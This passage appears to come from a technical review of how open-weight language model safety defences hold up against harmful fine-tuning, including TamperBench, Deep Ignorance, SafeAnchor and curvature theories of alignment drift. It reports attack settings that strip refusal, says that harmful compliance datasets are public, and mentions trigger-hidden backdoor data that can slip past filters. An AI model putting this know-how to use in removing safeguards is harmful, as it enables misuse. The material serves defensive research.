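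Qi, Wei and colleagues compare a defence to a safe, which isn't expected to resist every attack. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, which is useful to know even though the rating doesn't cover longer attacks. The researchers ask developers to state the equivalent limits for a model and then to search hard for failures within those limits, using attacks designed for the particular defence.

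### Giving the attacker more time

The simplest thing an attacker can change is the length of training. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, examined fifteen defences that developers can apply before release. Most try to stop harmful training from making progress. (Zloczower and colleagues call this "anchoring", although nothing holds the weights in place after release.) Three others, called self-destruction defences, let harmful training proceed but try to make it ruin the model's general ability. The training objectives of all fifteen follow four patterns:

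- Vaccine, Targeted Vaccine and four others train the model to stay safe under disturbances up to a certain size.
- RepNoise removes useful structure from the activations on harmful text that the model has at the time.
- Booster, TAR and several others simulate an attack, from a single step to a few dozen, and prepare the model for its result.
- SEAM and SDD link harmful learning to a loss of ability. SDD, for example, trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, so that undoing this should also damage its ability to follow instructions.

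Zloczower and colleagues expect all these defences to erode because each prepares for a limited attacker. A simple calculation shows why for the defences against disturbance. Suppose a model stays safe as long as its weights remain within a distance ρ of their released values, and each update moves them by at most s. The attacker then needs at least ρ/s updates to leave the protected region, or 200 if ρ is 2 and s is 0.01. The attacker chooses both s and the number of updates, so the defence guarantees only a minimum delay. Outside the region, nothing in the defence prevents the model from turning harmful, but an experiment is needed to find out whether it does.

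They built six defences (Vaccine, Booster, SDD, VAA, SAM-unlearning and CTRAP) into four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They then trained each model with LoRA for three passes over 9,000 harmful examples (3,375 steps) at each of three learning rates, giving 72 runs with a defence and 12 without. At 21 points in each run they measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT's automated judge, which scores from 0 to 1 how useful an answer is for the harmful request. They also measured general ability on 600 questions from four standard benchmarks. The attack was the same for every defence, so its success cannot come from knowledge of a particular one.

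Every defended model was more harmful after fine-tuning than at release, by 0.372 on average and by 0.022 at the least. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because a model that refuses nearly everything starts near zero and its score can hardly fall. The comparison with undefended models is more informative. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

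Results on the other models varied more. These are four of the runs at the highest learning rate.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness at release | Harmfulness at the end | General ability at release | General ability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.013 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr-7B | 0.028 | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA, Qwen3-8B | – | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
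| VAA, Zephyr-7B | at most 0.069 | at most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

VAA on Zephyr is the only clear success, since harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 at every learning rate. But VAA had already reduced Zephyr's general ability by over a third, from 0.664, before any attack. On Qwen3, VAA left the attacker with a model that had lost nearly half its general ability.

In most runs harmfulness rose during the first pass, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model, so the defences delayed the rise very little. This only partly fits the paper's title, which suggests that the defences hold at first and then wear away. The size of the attack probably matters as much as its length. A single pass contained 9,000 harmful examples, while the standard tests of Vaccine and Booster used about 100.

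Each run used one random seed, and all of them used the same harmful dataset. The experiment did not test any defence of the same type as RepNoise. Three passes is a short attack, so VAA might not keep protecting Zephyr under a longer one.

### Tuning the attack to the model

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues varied the kind of attack and its settings instead of its length. Their benchmark, TamperBench, contains nine ways of tampering with a model: two kinds of harmless fine-tuning, six kinds of harmful fine-tuning, and one attack that perturbs the model's internal representations without changing its weights. For each pair of model and attack, an automated search tried 40 settings. Among the settings that lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10%, they kept the one with the highest StrongREJECT score.

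Without the limit on lost ability, the search would have favoured broken models. The most harmful version of Qwen3-8B, for example, scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%.

They tested 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters, and for every one the search found an attack that raised the score above 0.74. The undefended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. One kind of attack did the most damage on 14 of the models, but other kinds did the most on the remaining seven, so testing with any single attack would have made some models look safer than they are. Larger models were no harder to break. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 after fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

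Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct whose developers had built in a defence. TAR did best, lowering the worst score by 0.12, but its accuracy on MMLU-Pro was only about 0.18 before any attack, against 0.45 for the original model. CRL, a method that disrupts the model's representations of harmful content, made no real difference under malicious attack (a worst score of 0.87 against 0.88), but it lowered the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26.

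Hossain, Kowal and colleagues also built seven defences with the settings their developers recommend, and applied each to three models. Booster, CRL, SDD and RSN-Tune changed the average score under malicious attack by at most 0.04 on two of the three models. Targeted Vaccine did worse on the Llama models, cutting MMLU-Pro accuracy to below 0.10 while the average score after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70.

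Recommended settings may be unfair to methods as sensitive as Booster, so the researchers also tuned Booster and TAR. They designed a weaker attack with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data, searched for the defence settings that best resisted it, and then searched for the best attack on the defended model. Booster lowered the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the pretrained Llama-3-8B. TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, every version still scored at least 0.82.

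The weak attack resembles the contaminated data that Booster was designed to handle, and a well-tuned defence can work in that situation. The earlier results on contaminated data are therefore consistent with the failures here. Most of the disagreement comes from using "robust" to describe different situations.

### Knowledge the model never had

Researchers have tested defences against fine-tuning attacks of very different lengths. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared ten earlier studies that used fine-tuning to bring out hazardous biology knowledge in models of at least a billion parameters. The longest attack in each study ran for between 8 and 3,000 steps, and in four of the studies it ran for 20 or fewer. These figures, including the 500 listed for TAR, are the number of steps tested. They don't show how long a defence held, because several of the attacks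 succeeded well before they ended.

The number of steps is also a crude measure of an attack's size. The 3,000-step attack processed one example at a time, so it covered at most 3,000 examples. TAR's 500 steps used batches of up to 128, so they could have covered as many as 64,000. An attack budget means little unless it includes both the number of steps and the batch size.

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models for 10,000 steps with batches of 16, using 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats. These models differ from the others in this section because the researchers removed documents about dangerous biology from the pretraining data and trained the models, which have 6.9 billion parameters, from scratch. They flagged suspicious documents with a keyword list, and in one version of the pipeline they then used a small classifier to choose which flagged documents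 to keep in the final stage of pretraining. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation for training.

The filtered models resisted the whole attack better than models protected after pretraining, and their general scores hardly changed. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid one of the post-training defences but did not change the filtered models' biology scores. RepNoise and TAR had failed the same kind of test.

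The likely reason is that the attacker has a different task. A model trained to refuse still has the answer in its weights, so fine-tuning only has to change whether the model gives it, and a short run can do that. If the knowledge was never in the weights, the attacker has to supply it, which takes data as well as computation. An anchor on refusal, however good, therefore protects something that takes little training to change.

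Filtering does not work for every trait, though. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data with toxic and harmful text filtered out, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that filtering can keep a model from learning precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not dispositions such as willingness to comply, which it can pick up almost anywhere. If that is right, a developer can't use filtering to protect refusal, honesty or resistance to flattery.

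Filtered models can also use dangerous information that somebody puts in the prompt. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles the activations on harmful text, helped against this, but no combination of defences resisted an attack that used both fine-tuning and documents in the prompt. The evidence is also limited because the models were weaker than other open models of their size and had no instruction training. The unfiltered model scored only 43% on the biology questions that can't be answered from the options alone, where guessing gives 25%, so there was little knowledge to remove.

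### Whether a higher cost is worth having

Defenders of built-in protection can reply that no protection is unbreakable and that making attacks harder is still valuable. Qi, Wei and colleagues accept this. They add that a defence which only stops harmless fine-tuning from weakening refusal would be useful progress, provided its developers say that is all it does. CRL's result on harmless data is an example.

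A safeguard's value against a determined attacker depends on whether removing it takes more training steps or better data. Extra training steps are easy to add. O'Brien and colleagues' attacks, the longest in their comparison, took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and they point out that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands. They expect good data to be the main obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and questions, only a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, cost more than $200,000 to make. It is still unknown how much data an attacker needs or how good it must be. Data is a much smaller obstacle to removing refusal, because collections of harmful requests with compliant answers are already public.

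Once someone removes a model's safeguards, they can publish the result for others to use without repeating the work. An attacker can also choose another open model of similar ability that has no defence, so a defence that lowers a model's general ability may drive honest users away without hindering the attacker much.

A provider that keeps the weights is in a much stronger position because it can screen the uploaded data, apply an anchor during training, test the finished model, and monitor its answers in use. An attacker has to get past all of these defences, and the provider can withdraw the model at any time. None of the defences is reliable alone. Attackers can write training data that look harmless to a filter, and Hossain, Kowal and colleagues cite attacks that hide the harmful behaviour behind a trigger or in a small share of the examples. O'Brien and colleagues expect filters on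 a model's inputs to reduce successful attacks without eliminating them.

The existing tests don't clearly show how much an anchor adds to such a system. Most of them mixed openly harmful examples into the task data, and a competent filter would have removed many of those before training. The anchor matters most for the examples that get through, such as the identity-shifting data that weakened Goel and colleagues' adaptive penalty. To measure its contribution, researchers would have to screen the data, let an attacker who knows the filter rewrite the examples it catches, and compare training with and without the anchor on whatever gets past the filter.

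## Long training and repeated specialization

Most tests of anchors use one short fine-tuning run, but organizations often do more training than that. A hospital may keep training a model on new records, and a software firm may adapt one model to medicine, then law, then code. Unlike the attackers in the previous section, these trainers don't want to remove the safeguards, but a constraint that held for one short run may still fail during longer or repeated training.

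Small losses of safety behaviour add up over repeated specialization. If each specialization leaves a model refusing 95% as many harmful requests as before, it will refuse 77% as many as the original after five specializations and 60% as many after ten. A provider that compared each version only with the previous one would see a small loss every time. The protected directions can also become outdated, because trainers usually calculate them from the starting model, which then changes. Even within a single training run, training may avoid the safety directions at first and move towards them later.

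### How a path bends towards the sensitive directions

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that even if the task gradient starts at right angles to the weight directions that matter to a safety behaviour, it won't stay that way. If d of a model's n weight directions are sensitive, a random update has only about d/n of its squared length in them. With 1,000 sensitive directions among 8 billion weights, that is one part in 8 million, but real updates aren't random.

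Let θ* be the starting model's weights and g the gradient of the task loss at θ*. P projects onto the sensitive directions, the strongest ones in a Fisher matrix F computed on safe answers. The loss of alignment Δu is the drop in the average log probability the model gives those answers.

1. Treat training as a continuous movement down the gradient, with time t equal to the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates. For small t, the path is

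   θ(t) − θ* = −t g + (t²/2) H g + O(t³),

   where H holds the second derivatives of the task loss. The second term appears because the gradient changes as the weights move.
2. Apply P. If Pg = 0, the first term vanishes, but the second remains unless Hg also avoids the sensitive directions. If the length of PHg is at least γ, the displacement in those directions is at least about γt²/2.
3. Assume that the starting model already gives the ideal safe answers. Small displacements then have no first-order effect on Δu, and a displacement δ in the sensitive directions costs at least about λδ²/2, where λ is the smallest curvature among them.
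4. Combine the two:

   Δu ≳ (λ/2)(γt²/2)² = λγ²t⁴/8.

The loss of alignment grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16. In their formal version, Springer and colleagues weight the displacement by F^½ when they define γ. This already includes the curvature in γ, and their proof gives γ²t⁴/8. Their stated result also keeps a factor of λ, which counts the curvature twice.

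Fine-tuning that barely affects safety at first can damage it later, as an example with two weights, a and b, shows. Suppose the task loss is −a − 0.1ab and the safety loss is b²/2. At a = b = 0, the task gradient changes only a. But as a grows, increasing b also reduces the task loss. After time t, a is about t and b is about 0.05t². The safety loss is then about 0.00125 at t = 1, where a test would find almost no damage, but 0.02 at t = 2 and 0.32 at t = 4.

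### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers ordinary, unconstrained training. If a projector removed the gradient along b at every step, b would stay at zero, and so would the safety loss. The theorem therefore shows that checking for orthogonality at the start is not enough, but it doesn't show that a projection applied throughout training, like GuardSpace's, will fail in this way.

Such a projection can fail if the sensitive directions move. Change the safety loss in the example to (b + 0.05a²)²/2. Only b matters at the start, but a matters more as it grows. Holding b at zero now gives a safety loss of 0.00125t⁴, the same fourth-power growth that the projection was supposed to prevent. With a minus sign instead of the plus, ordinary training would barely raise the safety loss, while the projection would still raise it. Springer and colleagues allow for moving directions in an appendix,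 but their correction grows with t², as the drift does, so the fourth-power law holds only if the drift is larger than the correction.

The proof also has a gap. Its error term is of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ for small t, so the lower bound can be negative. The exponent of 4 can still be justified. If the first-order change leaves the probabilities of the safe answers unchanged, their logarithms change by an amount of order t², and Δu is about half the average square of that change. But the constant then also depends on how the safe answers respond to movement along g. This response can add to the drift or cancel it, as in the example, so "inevitable" is too strong a word for the result.

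In practice, the task gradient may rarely start out orthogonal to the sensitive directions. When it overlaps with them from the beginning, the displacement grows in proportion to t and the loss in proportion to t², so the damage starts sooner. Zhang, Ma and colleagues found that task and safety gradients often conflict, which suggests that this simpler case applies.

The law also applies only to the onset of the loss, while t is small. Ten doublings of t would multiply the loss by about a trillion, so the law can't be used to extrapolate from a short run to a long one. It is still a reason to distrust a short test that found almost no damage.

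### The experiments behind the law

Springer and colleagues tested parts of their theory on two small models. They first checked whether the Fisher matrix has a few dominant directions, using gradients from 100 safe answers, with each gradient compressed to 4,096 numbers. The eigenvalues fell off sharply, but some of that drop was guaranteed because a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues for any model.

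They then fine-tuned the models on seven datasets, making one pass through the data for full fine-tuning and three for LoRA. Another language model scored the fine-tuned models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
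| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 mathematics problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 Alpaca examples chosen to weaken safety | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

In Springer and colleagues' table, LoRA training on summaries or mathematics left the Llama model's harmfulness unchanged, although they conclude that all fine-tuning increases it. They also computed an overlap score, which multiplies each finished weight update by the Fisher matrix on both sides. With full fine-tuning, but not with LoRA, the score separated most of the dangerous datasets from the harmless ones. It can't be used to predict a run's harmfulness before training because computing it requires the finished update. None of these experiments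 measured harmfulness at different points in training, so the fourth-power relationship remains untested.

Other measurements complicate the assumption that sharp directions are fixed. Guo, Chen and colleagues found that safety training made the Fisher matrix on safety examples much smaller and flatter. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, curvature rose again, mainly in the output weights of the last layers. At least some of the sharpness evidently develops during fine-tuning, so measuring it beforehand would miss that part.

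Four of the same researchers, Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026), made more careful claims in a June follow-up. They now describe the three conditions (few sensitive directions, an orthogonal start and enough curvature to turn the path) as sufficient for degradation, and say that curvature "can" cause drift. They claim that static first-order protection can fail under those conditions, whereas the earlier paper called current defences fundamentally insufficient. They also state explicitly that the fourth-power result is about onset.

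Practical evidence also suggests that safety loss is not inevitable. Kwak, Alssum and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, attribute many safety failures to poor training settings. They started with an unsafe response rate of 16% and reduced it by choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of updates. Keeping the learning rate and number of updates small also follows from the theory, since t is their product.

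### Several domains in turn

In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested an anchor on repeated specialization. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on medicine, then law, then code, using 5,000 harmless examples and three passes for each subject.

1. Compute a Fisher matrix for each layer's adapter weights on 500 safety examples, and keep the directions that hold 90% of its total. About eight directions per layer were enough.
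2. During training on a domain, remove the task gradient's component along those directions. Relax this in layers where safety matters less.
3. Add a KL penalty on the safety examples, with the model from the end of the previous domain as the reference.
4. After each domain, measure refusal on 200 prompts from HarmBench. If it has fallen below 95% of the starting model's rate, train for 200 more steps on a mixture of safety and domain data, and repeat this once if necessary.
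5. Compute the safety directions again on the new model and merge them with the old ones.

The safety score averages the refusal rate, a truthfulness score and a bias score, each out of 100, where higher is better. Guo, Wu and Yiu added finance and science in an extension. SafeGrad, like SPF, removes the part of the task gradient that conflicts with safety.

| Training | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
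|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| 10% safety data mixed in | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeGrad | 91.4 | 84.1 | 76.2 | 67.4 | 60.5 | 54.3 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

SafeAnchor preserved safety far better than the other methods and lost little task performance. Its average score on the three domains was 61.4 after training on code, compared with 62.7 for ordinary LoRA and 38.2 before any training. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, safety fell from 88.7 to 82.6 with SafeAnchor and to 39.2 with ordinary LoRA. The order of the domains made little difference, and SafeAnchor's final safety score on the Llama model stayed between 83.9 and 85.2 across all six orders.

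SafeAnchor still loses about two points per domain, with no sign of levelling off. At that rate, it would lose about 20 points over ten domains. Ordinary LoRA's losses grew over the first three domains and then shrank. After two domains it had lost 2.3 times as much as after one, far less than the 16 times that a fourth-power law would predict. This result doesn't refute the law, because the runs were long and the score isn't the quantity in the theorem, but it doesn't support the law either.

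In an ablation, the full SafeAnchor method scored 85.2 after three domains, and a version that computed the safety directions once and never updated them scored 80.1. Ordinary LoRA scored 43.6, so the fixed directions gave most of the protection. Updating them still helped, as expected if the directions move. Replay added 1.5 points and ran only three times in 15 domain adaptations.

Three features of the design could matter more over a longer series:

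- The reference for the KL penalty moves with the model, so drift in one domain becomes the norm for the next. Only the replay trigger compares the model with the original.
- That trigger measures refusal alone. After five domains the safety score was 89% of its starting value, and truthfulness or bias could go on slipping without setting off a replay.
- Each domain gets a new adapter, and the safety directions are expressed in the adapter's own weights B and A. A change ΔB alters the model by ΔB·A, so if the new adapter starts from a different A, an old direction no longer stands for the same change to the model.

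The ordinary LoRA baseline averages 24.9, so its three component scores add up to only about 75 out of 300. Even if that model refused nothing, its truthfulness and bias scores must also have been very low, which is surprising after training on harmless professional data. The separate scores would show whether the model had lost its safety behaviour or had degraded more generally.

### Whether replay brings safety back

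Replay relies on a little safety data being enough to repair a lot of drift. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) supports this. After fine-tuning had weakened safe behaviour, renewed safety training restored it much faster than the original training had produced it, so the earlier training evidently leaves a trace in the model. The paper also predicts that less varied fine-tuning data will cause a stronger rebound away from safety training, and its experiments support this. This is a concern for specialization, because the data for one job are usually narrow.

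Some quick recoveries are misleading. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models trained alternately towards and away from misalignment. At first, a few aligned examples seemed to erase the misalignment almost at once, but most of this effect came from a difference in answer length. When the researchers equalized the lengths and kept the content, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Safety examples are often short refusals, while task answers can be long, so a replay test should control for length.

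### When the penalty is lifted

Soligo et al. used a KL penalty to keep misalignment narrow, and the penalty had to work against the model's tendency to become generally misaligned. They found one direction in the model's activations for the narrow behaviour and another for general misalignment. The general direction also had more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text.

According to *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, the group's summary of the work, the narrow model became generally misaligned when training continued without the penalty. The penalty had held the model at a point where training on the data alone would not have settled, and training still favoured the general solution once the penalty was removed.

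In the one-token example, a penalty with λ = 10 holds the probability of complying, q, at 14%. The task data pushes up the score for complying (the number that the model turns into a probability) in proportion to 1 − q, which is 0.86 at that point, compared with 0.95 at the start. Without the penalty, training would therefore push the model towards complying almost as strongly as it did at the start.

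The later training in this experiment used the same harmful data, so the result may not apply when the second task is harmless. The risk is clearest when one team fine-tunes on flawed data under a penalty and another team continues on the same data without the penalty.

If the trainer keeps the penalty throughout, computes it on task examples and always uses the original starting model as the reference, the penalty also applies to everything the model learned in earlier specializations. Computing it on harmful and general prompts instead avoids most of that conflict. SafeAnchor computes its penalty on separate safety examples, but it replaces the reference after every domain.

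### Why later training reverses earlier training

Loss of safety may be one case of a broader effect in which harmless fine-tuning partly undoes earlier training. Poppi and Lukas (2026), in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, group this loss with the return of abilities that developers had tried to remove.

*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* examines how this happens in Pythia-70M, a small model with 70 million parameters. The researchers fine-tuned it, then trained it again on pretraining data and measured how each update s changed the loss L on the fine-tuning data:

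L(θ + s) − L(θ) ≈ s·∇L + ½ sᵀH_L s,

where H_L holds the second derivatives of L. The first term is positive when the two kinds of training conflict. The second can be positive even when they don't, because a step at right angles to the gradient still climbs if the loss curves upwards in that direction. This differs from Springer and colleagues' mechanism, where the curvature of the new task's loss turns the path. Here the old behaviour's own loss is curved, and a straight path is enough to damage it.

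The researchers mixed fine-tuning data with pretraining data and varied the proportions. As the share of fine-tuning data rose, the second term mattered more and the loss became sharper along the direction of the later updates. This may explain why mixing pretraining data into fine-tuning makes the result last longer. A developer could do the same during safety training, before anyone specializes the model. However, the evidence comes from a very small model, and the later training used pretraining text instead of a new task.

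A loss can be flat in most directions and sharp in the few that later training uses, so this need not contradict the finding by Guo, Chen and colleagues that safety training flattens the Fisher matrix.

### Using curvature to restore safety

If the old behaviour survives in some form, a trainer can try to restore it after each specialization. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*. They argue that fine-tuning leaves the shape of the loss on harmful content largely intact, and that it moves safety behaviour to less influential regions of the weights rather than erasing it.

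The paper's evidence includes a high correlation between the original and fine-tuned models' responses on harmful content, which its 2025 preprint also reports. But correlation ignores uniform shifts. If fine-tuning made every harmful answer more likely by the same factor, the correlation of the log probabilities would still be perfect, even though the model would be less safe.

Their method raises the loss on harmful answers with as little damage to the task as possible, using influence functions (estimates of how the weights would change if some training examples counted for more or less) and second-order optimization. The basic idea is to divide by the task's curvature. Let h be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and H_T the matrix of second derivatives of the task loss. Near a minimum of the task loss, a step s costs the task about ½ sᵀH_T s. For a fixed cost, the step that raises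 the harmful loss most is proportional to

H_T⁻¹ h.

Suppose the task loss has curvature 100 along one weight and 1 along the other, and the gradient of the harmful loss is h = (1, 1). A plain step of (0.1, 0.1) raises the harmful loss by 0.2 and the task loss by 0.505. The curvature-aware step (0.01, 1) raises the task loss by the same amount but the harmful loss by 1.01, about five times as much, because it mostly changes the weight that the task hardly depends on.

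A higher loss on harmful answers doesn't guarantee a sensible refusal, so a restored model also needs a coherence check. Nothing holds the repaired weights in place during the next specialization, so the trainer has to test the model after every stage and possibly repair it again.
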